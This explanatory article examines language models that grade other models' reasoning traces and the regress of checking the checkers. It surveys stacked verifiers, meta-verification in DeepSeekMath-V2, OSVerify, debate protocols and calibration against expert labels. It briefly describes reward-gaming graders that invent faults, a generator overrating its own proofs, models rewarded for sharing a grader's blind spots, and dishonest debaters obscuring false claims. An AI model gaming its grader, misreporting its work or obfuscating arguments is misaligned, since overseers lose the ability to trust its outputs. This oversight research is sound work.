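# Using language models to grade the chain-of-thought reasoning of other language models, and the problem of the grader's own reliability

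## Why models grade each other's reasoning, and why the grader needs checking

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions and solve problems. Most current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This is usually called chain of thought, and the steps written in one run are a *trace*. A trace may contain mistakes, so researchers and AI companies often ask another language model, the *grader* (also called a judge, verifier or critic), whether the steps are sound. The grader also makes mistakes. If another model checks the grader, that model may be wrong too, and researchers disagree about how the chain of checkers can end.

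### A trace and its grade

A short example comes from NTQR's *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*, a page in the documentation of a software package for evaluating classifiers without an answer key. The task is to compute (−1 + 7 + 7 + 9) × (−3 × −1 × 3 × 4). PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, solved it in four steps, which in shortened form are:

1. Call the brackets A and B, so that the problem is A × B.
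2. A = 22.
3. B = (−3 × −1) × (3 × 4) = 3 × 12 = 36.
4. A × B = 22 × 36 = 792.

Every step is correct, and so is the answer. Now suppose that step 3 computes 3 × 12 as 39. Step 4 then gives 22 × 39 = 858 with no further mistake, and the trace is flawed from step 3 onward. Or suppose that step 3 computes −3 × −1 as −3 and then −3 × 12 as 36. The two sign errors cancel, so the answer is again 792, and anyone who checks only the answer won't notice that the trace is flawed.

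A grader receives the problem, the trace and a set of instructions. The grading prompt of *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test suite for advanced mathematical proofs, numbers the steps of the proof and includes a reference solution where one exists. The grader must accept a valid method that differs from the reference, and must count a claim as correct only if the proof justifies it. It returns a written assessment, a list of errors and the number of the earliest wrong step. Under a prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), the grader also must not repair errors or fill gaps, and must flag a solution that reaches the right answer by guesswork. *RefGrader* (2025) includes a rubric that describes what each mark means. On its seven-point scale, a 5 means a correct main idea with one small but real flaw.

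Graders can produce four kinds of output. A *step verdict* judges one step, and an *error location* names the first wrong step or states that there is none. A *whole-trace verdict* judges the entire trace, and a *score* places the entire trace on a scale. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the whole-trace verdict from the step verdicts by a strict rule that one wrong step makes the solution wrong. Under this rule, a model can do fairly well on steps and very badly on solutions. In the paper's data, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no wrong steps.

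Locating an error is harder than detecting one, because a grader can correctly call a trace flawed but point to the wrong step. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes a *soundness mistake*, where the verifier places the first fault too late or finds none, from a *completeness mistake*, where it places the fault too early.

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines grading by a language model as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the thing to evaluate, C is the context (chiefly the instructions), ⊕ combines the two into one input, P is the model's probability distribution over outputs, and E is the resulting evaluation. On this definition, a grade is sampled from a distribution, so the same grader may pass a trace on one run and flag it on the next. Small changes in the wording of C can also shift its verdicts.

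### How a grader can be wrong

Suppose that 80 of 100 traces are flawed and 20 are sound. The correct verdicts on the traces are the *ground truth*, which may come from human experts, an answer key or a computation. A grader flags 60 of the flawed traces and 5 of the sound ones as flawed. Its *catch rate*, the share of flawed traces that it flags, is 75%. The 20 flawed traces that it grades as sound are *false passes*, and the 5 sound traces that it flags are *false alarms*.

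Plain accuracy is a poor summary of such results because a grader that flags every trace gets 80 of these 100 right without distinguishing sound traces from flawed ones. Researchers therefore often report *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of sound traces the grader passes and the share of flawed traces it flags. The grader in the example scores 75%, while one that flags everything scores 50%, the same as random guessing would on average.

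Papers don't use the same names for the grader's two errors. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats a valid solution as the positive case, so its "false negative" is a false alarm, in which the grader rejects a valid solution. In papers that treat a flaw in the solution as the positive case, a "false negative" is a false pass, in which the grader misses the flaw.

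### Why the answer alone is not enough

The easiest way to check a model is to compare its final answer with a known one. A program can do this instantly, and much of the training of reasoning models relies on it. But a model can reach the right answer through wrong steps. To test whether models can find mistakes in reasoning, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 PaLM 2 traces on five kinds of puzzle and recorded where the first mistake falls. In one trace from this dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, the model is sorting four words alphabetically and drops *hypochlorite* from the order in its fourth step, but still lists all four words correctly at the end.

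Traces that contain a mistake but reach the right answer are common in the part of the dataset on Dyck languages, which are puzzles about closing brackets in the right order. Of its 986 traces, 650 contain a mistake, but only 504 have a wrong answer. Even if every wrong-answer trace contains a mistake, so do at least 146 of the 482 right-answer traces, or 30%. A program assigned most of these labels by comparing the model's steps with steps generated by an algorithm, so the count depends on how well that matching worked. Human annotators labelled the traces for the logical deduction puzzles, with almost perfect agreement, and at least 39 of the 45 right-answer traces in that part contain a mistake.

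Wrong answers can also follow reasoning in which the annotators found no mistake. Of the 300 arithmetic traces, 255 have a wrong answer but only 238 have a marked mistake, so this happened in at least 17 of them.

Right answers with wrong steps become more common as tasks get harder, so the problem may persist even as models improve on PaLM 2, which is weak by present standards. In *ProcessBench* (2024), the share of right-answer solutions that contained a wrong step was 3.5% for GSM8K (grade-school math problems), 18.8% for MATH (high-school competitions), 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH (both olympiad-level). A similar pattern appeared in research mathematics in 2026, when Nie and colleagues ran their grading system on 11 preprints from OpenAI, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its area. The system found substantive mistakes in all 11, which human experts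 confirmed, but the main conclusions stood after revision.

How much a wrong step matters depends on the kind of text. Recent reasoning models produce long traces in which they try an approach, drop it and start again. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), 79.6% of the erroneous steps in such traces have no connection to the final answer, 6.0% contribute to an answer that is still correct, and only 14.4% lead to a wrong one. The strict rule of Pandit and colleagues suits a finished proof, but on a raw trace it would reject many arguments that are sound once the abandoned attempts are removed. A grader's instructions therefore have to specify whether errors in abandoned attempts count.

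Comparing final answers can't show whether a proof is correct, because a proof ends with the statement the problem asked for whether or not the argument holds. When AI systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, human experts had to judge each step of their proofs, including whether every lemma was stated and applied properly.

Expert reading of this kind is slow. Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of skilled work to label 200 solutions with a total of 1,860 steps, or about two and a half hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. Training a model generates far more solutions than anyone could read at that pace. The mathematician Henry Cohn, whom Nie and colleagues cite, warned in September 2026 that people who produce AI-generated solutions without verifying them shift substantial work onto the research community.

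Nie and colleagues give a formula for that work. Let p be the share of candidate solutions that are valid, *a* the grader's false alarm rate (the share of valid solutions that it flags) and *f* its false pass rate (the share of invalid ones that it passes, which is one minus the catch rate). If experts read only what the grader passes, then for each valid solution among these they must read, on average,

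1 + (1 − p) *f* / (p (1 − *a*))

solutions. With p at 5% and no grader, the number is 20. A grader with *a* at 5% and *f* at 50% brings it down to 11, and halving *f* again brings it down to 6. The price is that one valid solution in twenty never reaches a reader. Where valid solutions are rare and precious, that loss may matter more than the saved hours, which is why Nie and colleagues fix a ceiling on false alarms first and only then try to raise the catch rate.

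Developers also check traces for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test or mislead the user, and use models to help because there are too many traces for people to read. A trace is useful for this only to the extent that it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what actually led the model to its action or answer.

### The regress

Suppose that a grader passes a trace. This is evidence that the trace is sound only as far as the grader passes sound traces more often than flawed ones. In terms of odds, with *a* and *f* as before,

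odds of soundness after a pass = odds before × (1 − *a*) / *f*.

A grader's verdict of "correct" looks the same whatever its error rates, but the probability that the trace is sound depends on them. If half the traces in a batch are sound and the grader has a false alarm rate of 10%, a trace that passes has a 90% chance of being sound when the false pass rate is also 10%. That chance falls to 64% when the false pass rate is 50%. When it is 90%, the grader passes flawed and sound traces equally often, so the chance stays at 50%, as it was before grading.

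To know which case applies, we need *a* and *f*, and the direct way to measure them is to run the grader on traces whose correct verdicts we already have. For new and difficult traces those verdicts are usually missing, which is the reason for using a grader at all. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys arrangements in which another model judges the grader's verdicts. But that model also has an unknown false alarm rate and false pass rate. Its approval of the grader is evidence only to the extent that it is reliable itself, and a third model used to check its reliability would need checking too. This is the *regress*, which NTQR likens to "turtles all the way down", after the story of a world that rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on.

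A second grader can still help, since two graders that err on different traces can catch more mistakes together than either does alone. The gain depends on how often both err on the same trace, which is also unknown. If they share every mistake, their agreement adds nothing. Silva and colleagues consider meta-judging promising but list biases shared across models as one of its unsolved problems.

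### Older forms of the problem

Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, point out that supervising supervisors is a classic problem in economics and in epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

Checking a grader with another grader raises the problem that epistemologists call the regress of justification. A belief needs a reason, and that reason needs a further reason, which raises the question of whether the chain ever ends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces a closely related problem to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. In the version given by the twentieth-century philosopher Roderick Chisholm, we cannot say what we know without a criterion of knowledge, and we cannot settle on a criterion without already knowing some cases. Similarly, we need a reliable grader to identify sound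 reasoning traces, but we need traces already known to be sound or flawed to identify a reliable grader.

Economists meet the regress in the principal-agent problem. A principal who lacks the time or ability to watch an agent's work can hire a monitor, but the monitor is another agent. Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), describes an "infinite regress of guardians" and notes that an infinite number of guardians is not usually available. Yet societies do enforce many of their rules, so in practice the chain must end somewhere. Hurwicz explains this partly by incentives, since voters can remove a corrupt official and an ambitious judge has reason to stay honest. This part of his explanation carries over badly to graders, which may pass faulty reasoning because they cannot see the error, though his other examples fit better.

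Philosophers who reject scepticism have three classic answers to the regress, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* sets side by side.

Foundationalists stop the chain at something they trust on other grounds. David Hume thought reasons had to end in "some fact which is present to your memory or senses". Hurwicz mentions parking-lot devices that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit, with no guard on duty, and people honest enough to need no guard. For graders, the chain might stop at expert labels or a program that computes the answer.

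Infinitists let the chain of reasons go on without end. They hold that every reason is open to challenge, and that a longer chain can make a belief better justified. Aristotle objected that a finite mind cannot grasp an endless series, and nobody can run an endless series of graders either. Applying infinitism to graders therefore means adding a condition that each check must be easier than the one before, until even a weak checker, or a person in a hurry, can do it reliably.

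In the most common version of coherentism, a belief is justified by its place in a set of beliefs that support one another. Hurwicz imagines three guards in a circle. The first guards a treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. He adds that the circle works if being watched makes a guard truthful. But a set of verdicts can be consistent and still wrong, as when every grader misses the same error.

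Current work on graders takes up these answers in four ways:

- On one view, checking a piece of reasoning is easier than producing it, so developers can stack checkers and give each a simpler task than the last.
- Another treats the grader as a measuring instrument, whose error rates people can estimate from a limited set of labels that they trust.
- Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues look to disagreement between graders, which can expose errors without an answer key; the documentation of NTQR presents such methods as a way to end "endless monitoring chains".
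- The remaining view is that the last checker must not be a language model but something like a proof assistant, a program that mechanically checks proofs in a formal language; *VeryTrace* (2026) goes part of the way, translating traces into explicit claims and combining fixed, rule-based checks with audits by language models.

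## First view: checking is easier than producing, so checkers can be stacked

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 2,021 takes some searching, while checking that 43 × 47 = 2,021 takes one multiplication. Many tasks are easier to check than to produce, and the first view applies the same idea to checking itself. To grade a long proof, a model has to search every line for possible errors. Once it reports a fault, such as a division by zero in the ninth line, a second model only has to examine that line. If the second model's report is easier still to check, a third model can check it, and so on. The regress is then not a serious problem, because each level leaves less doubt and the last check is simple enough for a person or a weak model to do reliably.

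### Evidence that the task gets easier

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 32 graduates, who were given sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. At the first level, participants answered a question directly. At the second, they critiqued two such answers, reading them with the working and then giving their own. At the third, they also read two of these critiques, and two of the five tasks had a fourth level. On high-school mathematics, which had all four, accuracy rose from 66% at the first level to 83%, 91% and 94%, while the time per question stayed at about 15 minutes.

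Part of this gain comes from the extra work behind the higher levels. A top-level critique draws on about as much effort as seven direct answers, and a majority vote among direct answers with the same total effort reached 86%. The stacking itself therefore accounts for about 8 of the 27 points. When the participants reviewed chains of critiques written by a language model, their accuracy fell from the second level of critique to the third in three of four comparisons.

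Models gained much less from the extra levels. On hard questions from the MATH competition dataset, Qwen2.5 14B went from 32% to 35%, 35% and 36% at successive levels. When both answers it was reviewing were wrong, it found the right one about 1% of the time, and higher levels did no better. Qwen2.5 14B is a small model from 2024, and far stronger ones now exist, but the result points to a weakness in the argument. Checking at a higher level is easier because the level below has already located the problem. If the lower levels missed the error, the higher-level checker has to find it from scratch.

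More recent evidence comes from OSVerify, the grading system of Nie and colleagues, which splits grading into two jobs. An *error proposer* looks for possible errors in the whole proof, each half and each quarter. An *error validator* then receives the problem, the full proof and one proposed error, and classifies the error as not real, minor or substantial. OSVerify runs the validator several times on each proposed error and rejects the proof if a large enough share of the verdicts on any one error are "substantial".

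Nie and colleagues had the same model, gpt-oss-120b, judge both whole proofs and single proposed errors in solutions to research-level problems. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on single proposed errors. This gap may overstate the benefit of checking single errors, because the two scores cover different items and some proposed errors may be easy to reject. It is fairer to compare how many flawed solutions each complete system catches. At a 5% false alarm rate, a vote among 16 whole-proof verdicts caught 36% of them and OSVerify caught 58%. OSVerify also did better when both methods used the same amount of computation.

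The validator can only confirm errors that the proposer has found. Nie and colleagues gained nothing on Hard2Verify by training the validator further, because it already confirmed as flawed nearly all the solutions in which the proposer had found a real error.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) built an early version of the first level. They trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to write comments on faults in code. To get bugs with known descriptions, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors also checked that an existing critic model missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and these rankings supplied the training signal.

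CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues also ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a human rater had marked as flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating of such examples that much only 6% of the time.

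But CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones, so the researchers could reduce the invented bugs only by missing more real ones. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones, so people were doing the second level of checking. McAleese and colleagues described critique as only the first step of *recursive reward modelling*, a plan in which models help people to evaluate other models at successive levels, and they did not know when a second step would become necessary.

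### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trains a checker of the checker

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a model for that second level. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began with 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or a critical gap.

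The researchers then trained a grader by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For each proof the grader writes an analysis of the faults and gives a score s′. If the expert's score is s, the reward is

R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

R_format is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. If the expert scored a proof 0.5, a grader that also gives it 0.5 earns the full reward of 1, and a grader that gives it 1 earns 0.5.

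This reward depends only on the score, so a grader can earn all of it with a worthless analysis. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its fifth line assumes the conclusion. A grader that misses this mistake, invents a sign error in the second line, and gives the proof 0 receives the full reward.

To close this loophole, experts also scored the grader's analyses. They looked at whether the reported faults existed and whether those faults justified the score. Shao and colleagues used the results to train a *meta-verifier*, a model that scores an analysis in the same way, and added its score to the grader's reward:

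R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

Because the terms are multiplied together, the invented sign error now reduces the whole reward to 0. The researchers trained the improved grader on both kinds of expert data, so one model can do both jobs.

The next step was to train a *generator*, the model that writes the proofs. Shao and colleagues had noticed that when they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same output, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded it for honest self-assessment as well as for good proofs:

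R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z).

R_Y is the grader's score for the proof. R_Z is high when the generator's own score matches the grader's and the faults it lists are real. A generator that writes a worthless proof can still earn 0.24 by assessing it accurately, but earns nothing if it gives the proof full marks.

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and expert labelling became slower. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic rule:

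1. The grader writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model makes *m* meta-checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score as its label. If no reported fault survives in any analysis, the proof receives a 1. In all other cases the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

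With *n* = 16 and *k* = 3, for example, three valid analyses that give the proof 0 are enough to label it 0, provided that 0 is the lowest score. If only one or two are valid, the rule does not assign a label. This rule replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but give no agreement rate.

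Human experts graded the final model's contest proofs, so its scores do not depend on its own grader. The model fully solved 5 of the 6 problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 4 of the 6 problems of the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but these comparisons are weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own grader marked the proofs.

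### What the second check leaves uncovered

The contest results show that a model can improve a great deal when it learns from a stacked grader. They are much weaker evidence of how often that grader passes a flawed proof, because experts assessed only the highest-scoring proof for each problem, and only 4 of the 24 problems in the three contests ended without a complete solution.

Shao and colleagues measure the effect of meta-verification mainly by the average quality score of the grader's analyses, which rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training. But the meta-verifier gave both scores, and training had rewarded the grader for scoring well with it. The grader may have invented fewer faults, or it may have learned to describe invented faults more convincingly. Expert scores for the new analyses would distinguish the two. The grader's accuracy in scoring the proofs themselves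 stayed the same, so any improvement was in its explanations.

The meta-verifier's instructions leave a larger gap. If an analysis reports no faults, the meta-verifier must accept its treatment of errors as reasonable, even when the proof contains obvious errors. It can therefore catch false alarms but not missed errors. The labelling rule has the same limit, because meta-checks run only on analyses that report a fault. If all *n* analyses miss a flaw, the proof receives the label 1 and enters the training data as an example of a sound proof.

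The generator's reward can make this worse. Suppose the grader misses a flaw and scores the proof 1. If the generator also scores the proof 1, it gets the full reward of 1. If it correctly scores the proof 0, the mismatch with the grader's score reduces R_Z to 0 and the total reward to 0.76. Training thus rewards the generator for sharing the grader's blind spots.

The meta-verification prompt in *AdvancedMathBench* covers false passes. It includes the expert's verdict and comments and is used to check whether the grader found the first fatal error, so it works only for proofs that an expert has already read.

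DeepSeek guards against false passes by repeating the check. In its most intensive mode, the model starts with 64 candidate proofs, checks each one 64 times, and rewrites the best candidates for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passes all 64 checks. The strength of this protection depends on *q*, the probability that a single check catches the flaw in a given proof. If the checks are independent samples from the same model, the probability that all 64 miss the flaw is (1 − *q*)^64.

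| Chance that one check catches the flaw | Chance that all 64 checks miss it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 4% |
| 1% | 53% |
| 0% | 100% |

Passing 64 checks is strong evidence that a proof has no flaw of the kind the model detects one time in ten, but it is no evidence against flaws the model never detects. A real collection of flawed proofs will contain both kinds. If the model never detects 5% of the flaws and has a 10% chance per check of catching each of the others, 64 checks leave 5.1% undetected, and a thousand checks still leave 5%. Repetition therefore lowers the miss rate only to the share of flaws that the model can't detect, and nobody knows how large that share is.

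Repeating the check also produces more false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of reporting a fault that isn't there, a sound proof passes all 64 only 4% of the time. A strict rule that acts on a few rejections is therefore usable only if something removes the false alarms first. The meta-verifier does this, so it is valuable despite its limits and indirectly helps to catch real flaws.

Nie and colleagues observed the ceiling when they raised the number of whole-proof verdicts from 1 to 64. The catch rate rose and then levelled off at every limit on false alarms that they tried. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes such blind spots as invisible to the verifier that has them and says denser sampling cannot reveal them. Another level of checking can move a blind spot but not eliminate it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on the use of AI agents in economic theory, draws the practical lesson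 that "a verifier that fails to break a claim does not certify it".

Different models may have different blind spots, so using varied checkers should help more than repeating one. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) tested this by simulating four verifiers with independent blind regions, where any one verifier could reject an answer. The share of blind-region errors that got through fell from 76% to 40%. Independence of the blind regions alone would have reduced it to about 24%, but the verifiers also made occasional mistakes outside those regions. Real models' blind spots may overlap more than the simulated ones, because models often share training data and methods.

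### Debate and interactive proofs

Theoretical computer science offers a stronger version of the first view, in which a weak checker can test a much stronger prover and the chance of error has a known limit. In a standard example, a colour-blind checker has two balls that look identical to her. The prover says one is red and the other green. She puts the balls behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

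This is an *interactive proof*. The calculation resembles the one for 64 checks, but it holds for every prover, however clever, because the prover cannot see the coin that supplies the randomness. When a grader rereads a proof, its chance of catching the flaw depends on its abilities and may be zero.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, which uses two strong AI systems and a weak judge. One system defends an answer and the other attacks it, and at each turn they narrow the dispute to a smaller claim. Suppose they disagree about the result of a million-step computation. The first system states the computation's result at the halfway point, and the second chooses the half it considers wrong. After 20 rounds of halving, the dispute is about a single step, which the judge can check directly.

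*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the formal result that, if both sides play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows only moderately with the length of the question. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it directly would take an extremely long time.

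In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one system submits a large change to a program and another challenges a particular function. The dispute narrows to one call to a library, and then to which version of the library the company runs. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

The main objection is that real systems do not play optimally. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that its honest opponent cannot find the false one, even if both debaters know that one subclaim must be false. The opponent then has nothing specific to show the judge. This is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it arose without prompting in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020. A "doubly efficient" form of debate from 2024 avoids the problem, but the debaters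 must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, which gives up much of the effort that debate was meant to save.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing what the opponent has to do. In their protocol, a *prover*, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and an *estimator*, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice must then pick one probability and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, because if neither side can locate it, Alice cannot show that any of his probabilities is wrong, and he wins. The researchers prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice while using a comparable amount of computation.

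The protocol may also reject correct arguments. An honest Alice is sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not change the conclusion. A long mathematical proof can easily fail this test. If a conclusion needs 100 independent steps and Bob gives each a probability of 99%, all of them hold with a probability of only 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that some correct arguments will be rejected because the protocol cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. Alice can still win if she finds another, stable way to split the same claim.

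An earlier preprint contained an error in the main theorem because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. The paper's last three authors found and repaired the error, and the July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

Debate does not end the regress with models alone. The formal model's guarantees depend on a person answering the smallest questions correctly. If a language model replaces the person, its error rate matters again. *The Oversight Game* cites a 2024 study in which weak models could oversee strong ones in some settings, but not when the gap in ability became too large. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that safety arguments based on debate need further assumptions about training and deployment.

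### Stacked checkers in research mathematics

In 2026 researchers began to use stacked checkers on problems with no published solution. Google DeepMind (2026) described Aletheia, an agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model that runs a generator, a verifier and a reviser in a loop. The verifier looks for flaws in candidate solutions written in ordinary language. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved 6 of the 10 problems in First Proof, a set of research problems whose solutions mathematicians had kept unpublished. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, adds that a majority of assessors accepted these six, so people made the final judgment.

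Other systems divide the checking by what each check examines. *QED* (2026) first compares, word by word, the statement a proof establishes with the original problem, and checks the proof's completeness, citations and overall structure. It checks the individual steps only if the proof passes all of these checks. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, an internal verifier criticises each attempt during the search. Three separate runs of GPT-5.5 then judge the final proof without seeing the internal verdicts, and at least two must pass it. Using three runs reduces chance errors but doesn't help with flaws that GPT-5.5 consistently misses.

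Stacking becomes riskier when later work builds on earlier verdicts. Liu describes Danus, a system he helped build, in which several AI workers prove small statements and submit them to a verifier. Accepted statements enter a shared *fact graph*, where other workers can use them without rereading the proofs. *Turing Agent* (2026) points out that this acceptance rests on review by a language model, not formal proof checking. In one five-day run, Danus accepted 3,157 statements, of which the main theorem needed 499, with chains of dependence up to 54 statements long.

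At this scale, even rare false passes matter. If each accepted statement independently had a 0.1% chance of being false, the chance that all 499 were true would be 61%. Raising that to 95% would require an error rate of about 0.01% per statement. Danus has some protection, since withdrawing a statement also removes everything that depends on it, and the verifier rereads the finished paper. Liu still lists occasional false passes as a limitation and warns that false lemmas can accumulate and ruin a run. In Pharos, the successor to Danus for stronger models, workers spend an hour or two on each harder statement. One Pharos proof used only 4 of 273 accepted statements, so errors had fewer places to enter, but each check was more demanding.

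OSVerify was partly a response to this problem, and its use on research papers is the best evidence that well-designed stacking works better than plain repetition. Liu and two co-authors used AI to help prove the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, and two Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, reviewed an early version of the proof in twelve rounds without finding anything wrong. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found a mistake and proposed repairs for the three passages that depended on it. Nie and colleagues report that human readers had also missed the mistake.

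A manuscript on a conjecture that Joel Kamnitzer presented in 2022 went through a similar process. OSVerify found a major error that an earlier AI review had missed. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof. These cases show that a dozen clean reviews can be weak evidence that a proof is correct, and that giving an older model a narrower task can let it find errors that newer models missed. They can't be used to estimate how often OSVerify succeeds, because Liu, a co-author of the OSVerify paper, chose them.

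False alarms are a problem at this level too. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an agent that failed in three runs to validate Aletheia's correct proof, which relied on a linearity assumption that the problem left implicit. When the researchers supplied the assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, the agent raised a false alarm over a formula it had found online, then correctly withdrew it. A checker would not have this help on an open problem.

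Nie and colleagues used human experts as a further check on OSVerify. They paired OSVerify with a problem-solving agent on three open statements related to the Langlands program, a large network of conjectures that links number theory to other fields. OSVerify passed the final proofs, and the experts then examined and confirmed them.

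## Second view: a grader is an instrument to be calibrated against trusted labels

Experts made the final judgment on the proofs that OSVerify passed, but they could read only a few. On the second view, experts should spend their limited time measuring the grader. They label a sample of traces as sound or flawed, and a count then shows how often the grader flags each kind. The expert labels are the final check, so no other model has to evaluate the grader.

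Health authorities already use screening tests this way. A test for a disease misses some patients and wrongly flags some healthy people, but an authority that knows how often each happens can still estimate how many people have the disease, even without knowing why the test failed in a particular patient. Likewise, we can draw sound conclusions from a large number of a grader's verdicts without improving the grader or understanding how it reaches them. A mediocre grader with known error rates can be more useful than an excellent one that nobody has measured, because without measurements nobody can tell how accurate it is.

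### Where trusted step labels come from

A *process reward model* is a grader that scores each step of a trace, for example by estimating the probability that the step is correct. Developers use these scores to choose among candidate solutions or to reward a model during training. Training the grader and measuring its error rates both require step labels, but they need separate sets, since the grader may do better on traces it was trained on.

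The most direct source of trusted labels is human annotators. PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released in 2023, contains about 800,000 human labels on the steps of model-written solutions to problems from MATH. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first mistake, so the labels can't measure how well a grader judges later steps. Annotators can also overlook subtle errors. OpenAI selected many convincing solutions with wrong answers, because these were the most useful for training its grader. A catch rate measured on such a selection may be lower than on ordinary traces.

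Math-Shepherd, also from 2023, labels steps using known final answers instead of annotators. A model continues the solution from each step several times, and a program checks how often the continuations reach the right answer. The score can be binary, where a step is good if at least one continuation succeeds, or graded, where the score is the share that succeed.

This method measures how promising a step is, which is not quite the same as its correctness. A model may recover from a wrong step, or reach the right answer through further mistakes. It may also fail after a correct step because the rest of the problem is too hard for it. If, for one of these reasons, a continuation succeeds one time in ten, at least one of eight continuations will succeed 57% of the time, so the strict label is close to a coin toss whether the step is right or wrong. The method also needs a final answer to compare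 with, which a proof does not have.

In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team compared these sources in a study of process reward models and combined two of them. They kept a trace only if the continuation scores and a language-model judge placed the first error at the same step. This removes many bad labels, but the two methods can agree on a wrong step, and one of them is itself a language model whose reliability is in question. The filter also tends to remove hard cases, where the methods are most likely to disagree, so a grader tested only on the remaining traces will probably look better than it is.

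### From the flagged share to the flawed share

Let *p* be the share of traces that are flawed, *c* the grader's catch rate and *a* its false alarm rate. (In the earlier formula for expert reading time, *p* was the share of valid solutions and *f* the false pass rate. Here *f* is the share of all traces that the grader flags.) The grader flags a share *c* of the flawed traces and a share *a* of the sound ones, so

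*f* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*a*.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *f* = *a* + *p*(*c* − *a*), and therefore

*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*).

Suppose that a grader has a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and that 20% of the traces are flawed. Out of 1,000 traces, the counts are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed traces | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Sound traces | 160 | 640 | 800 |
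| All traces | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

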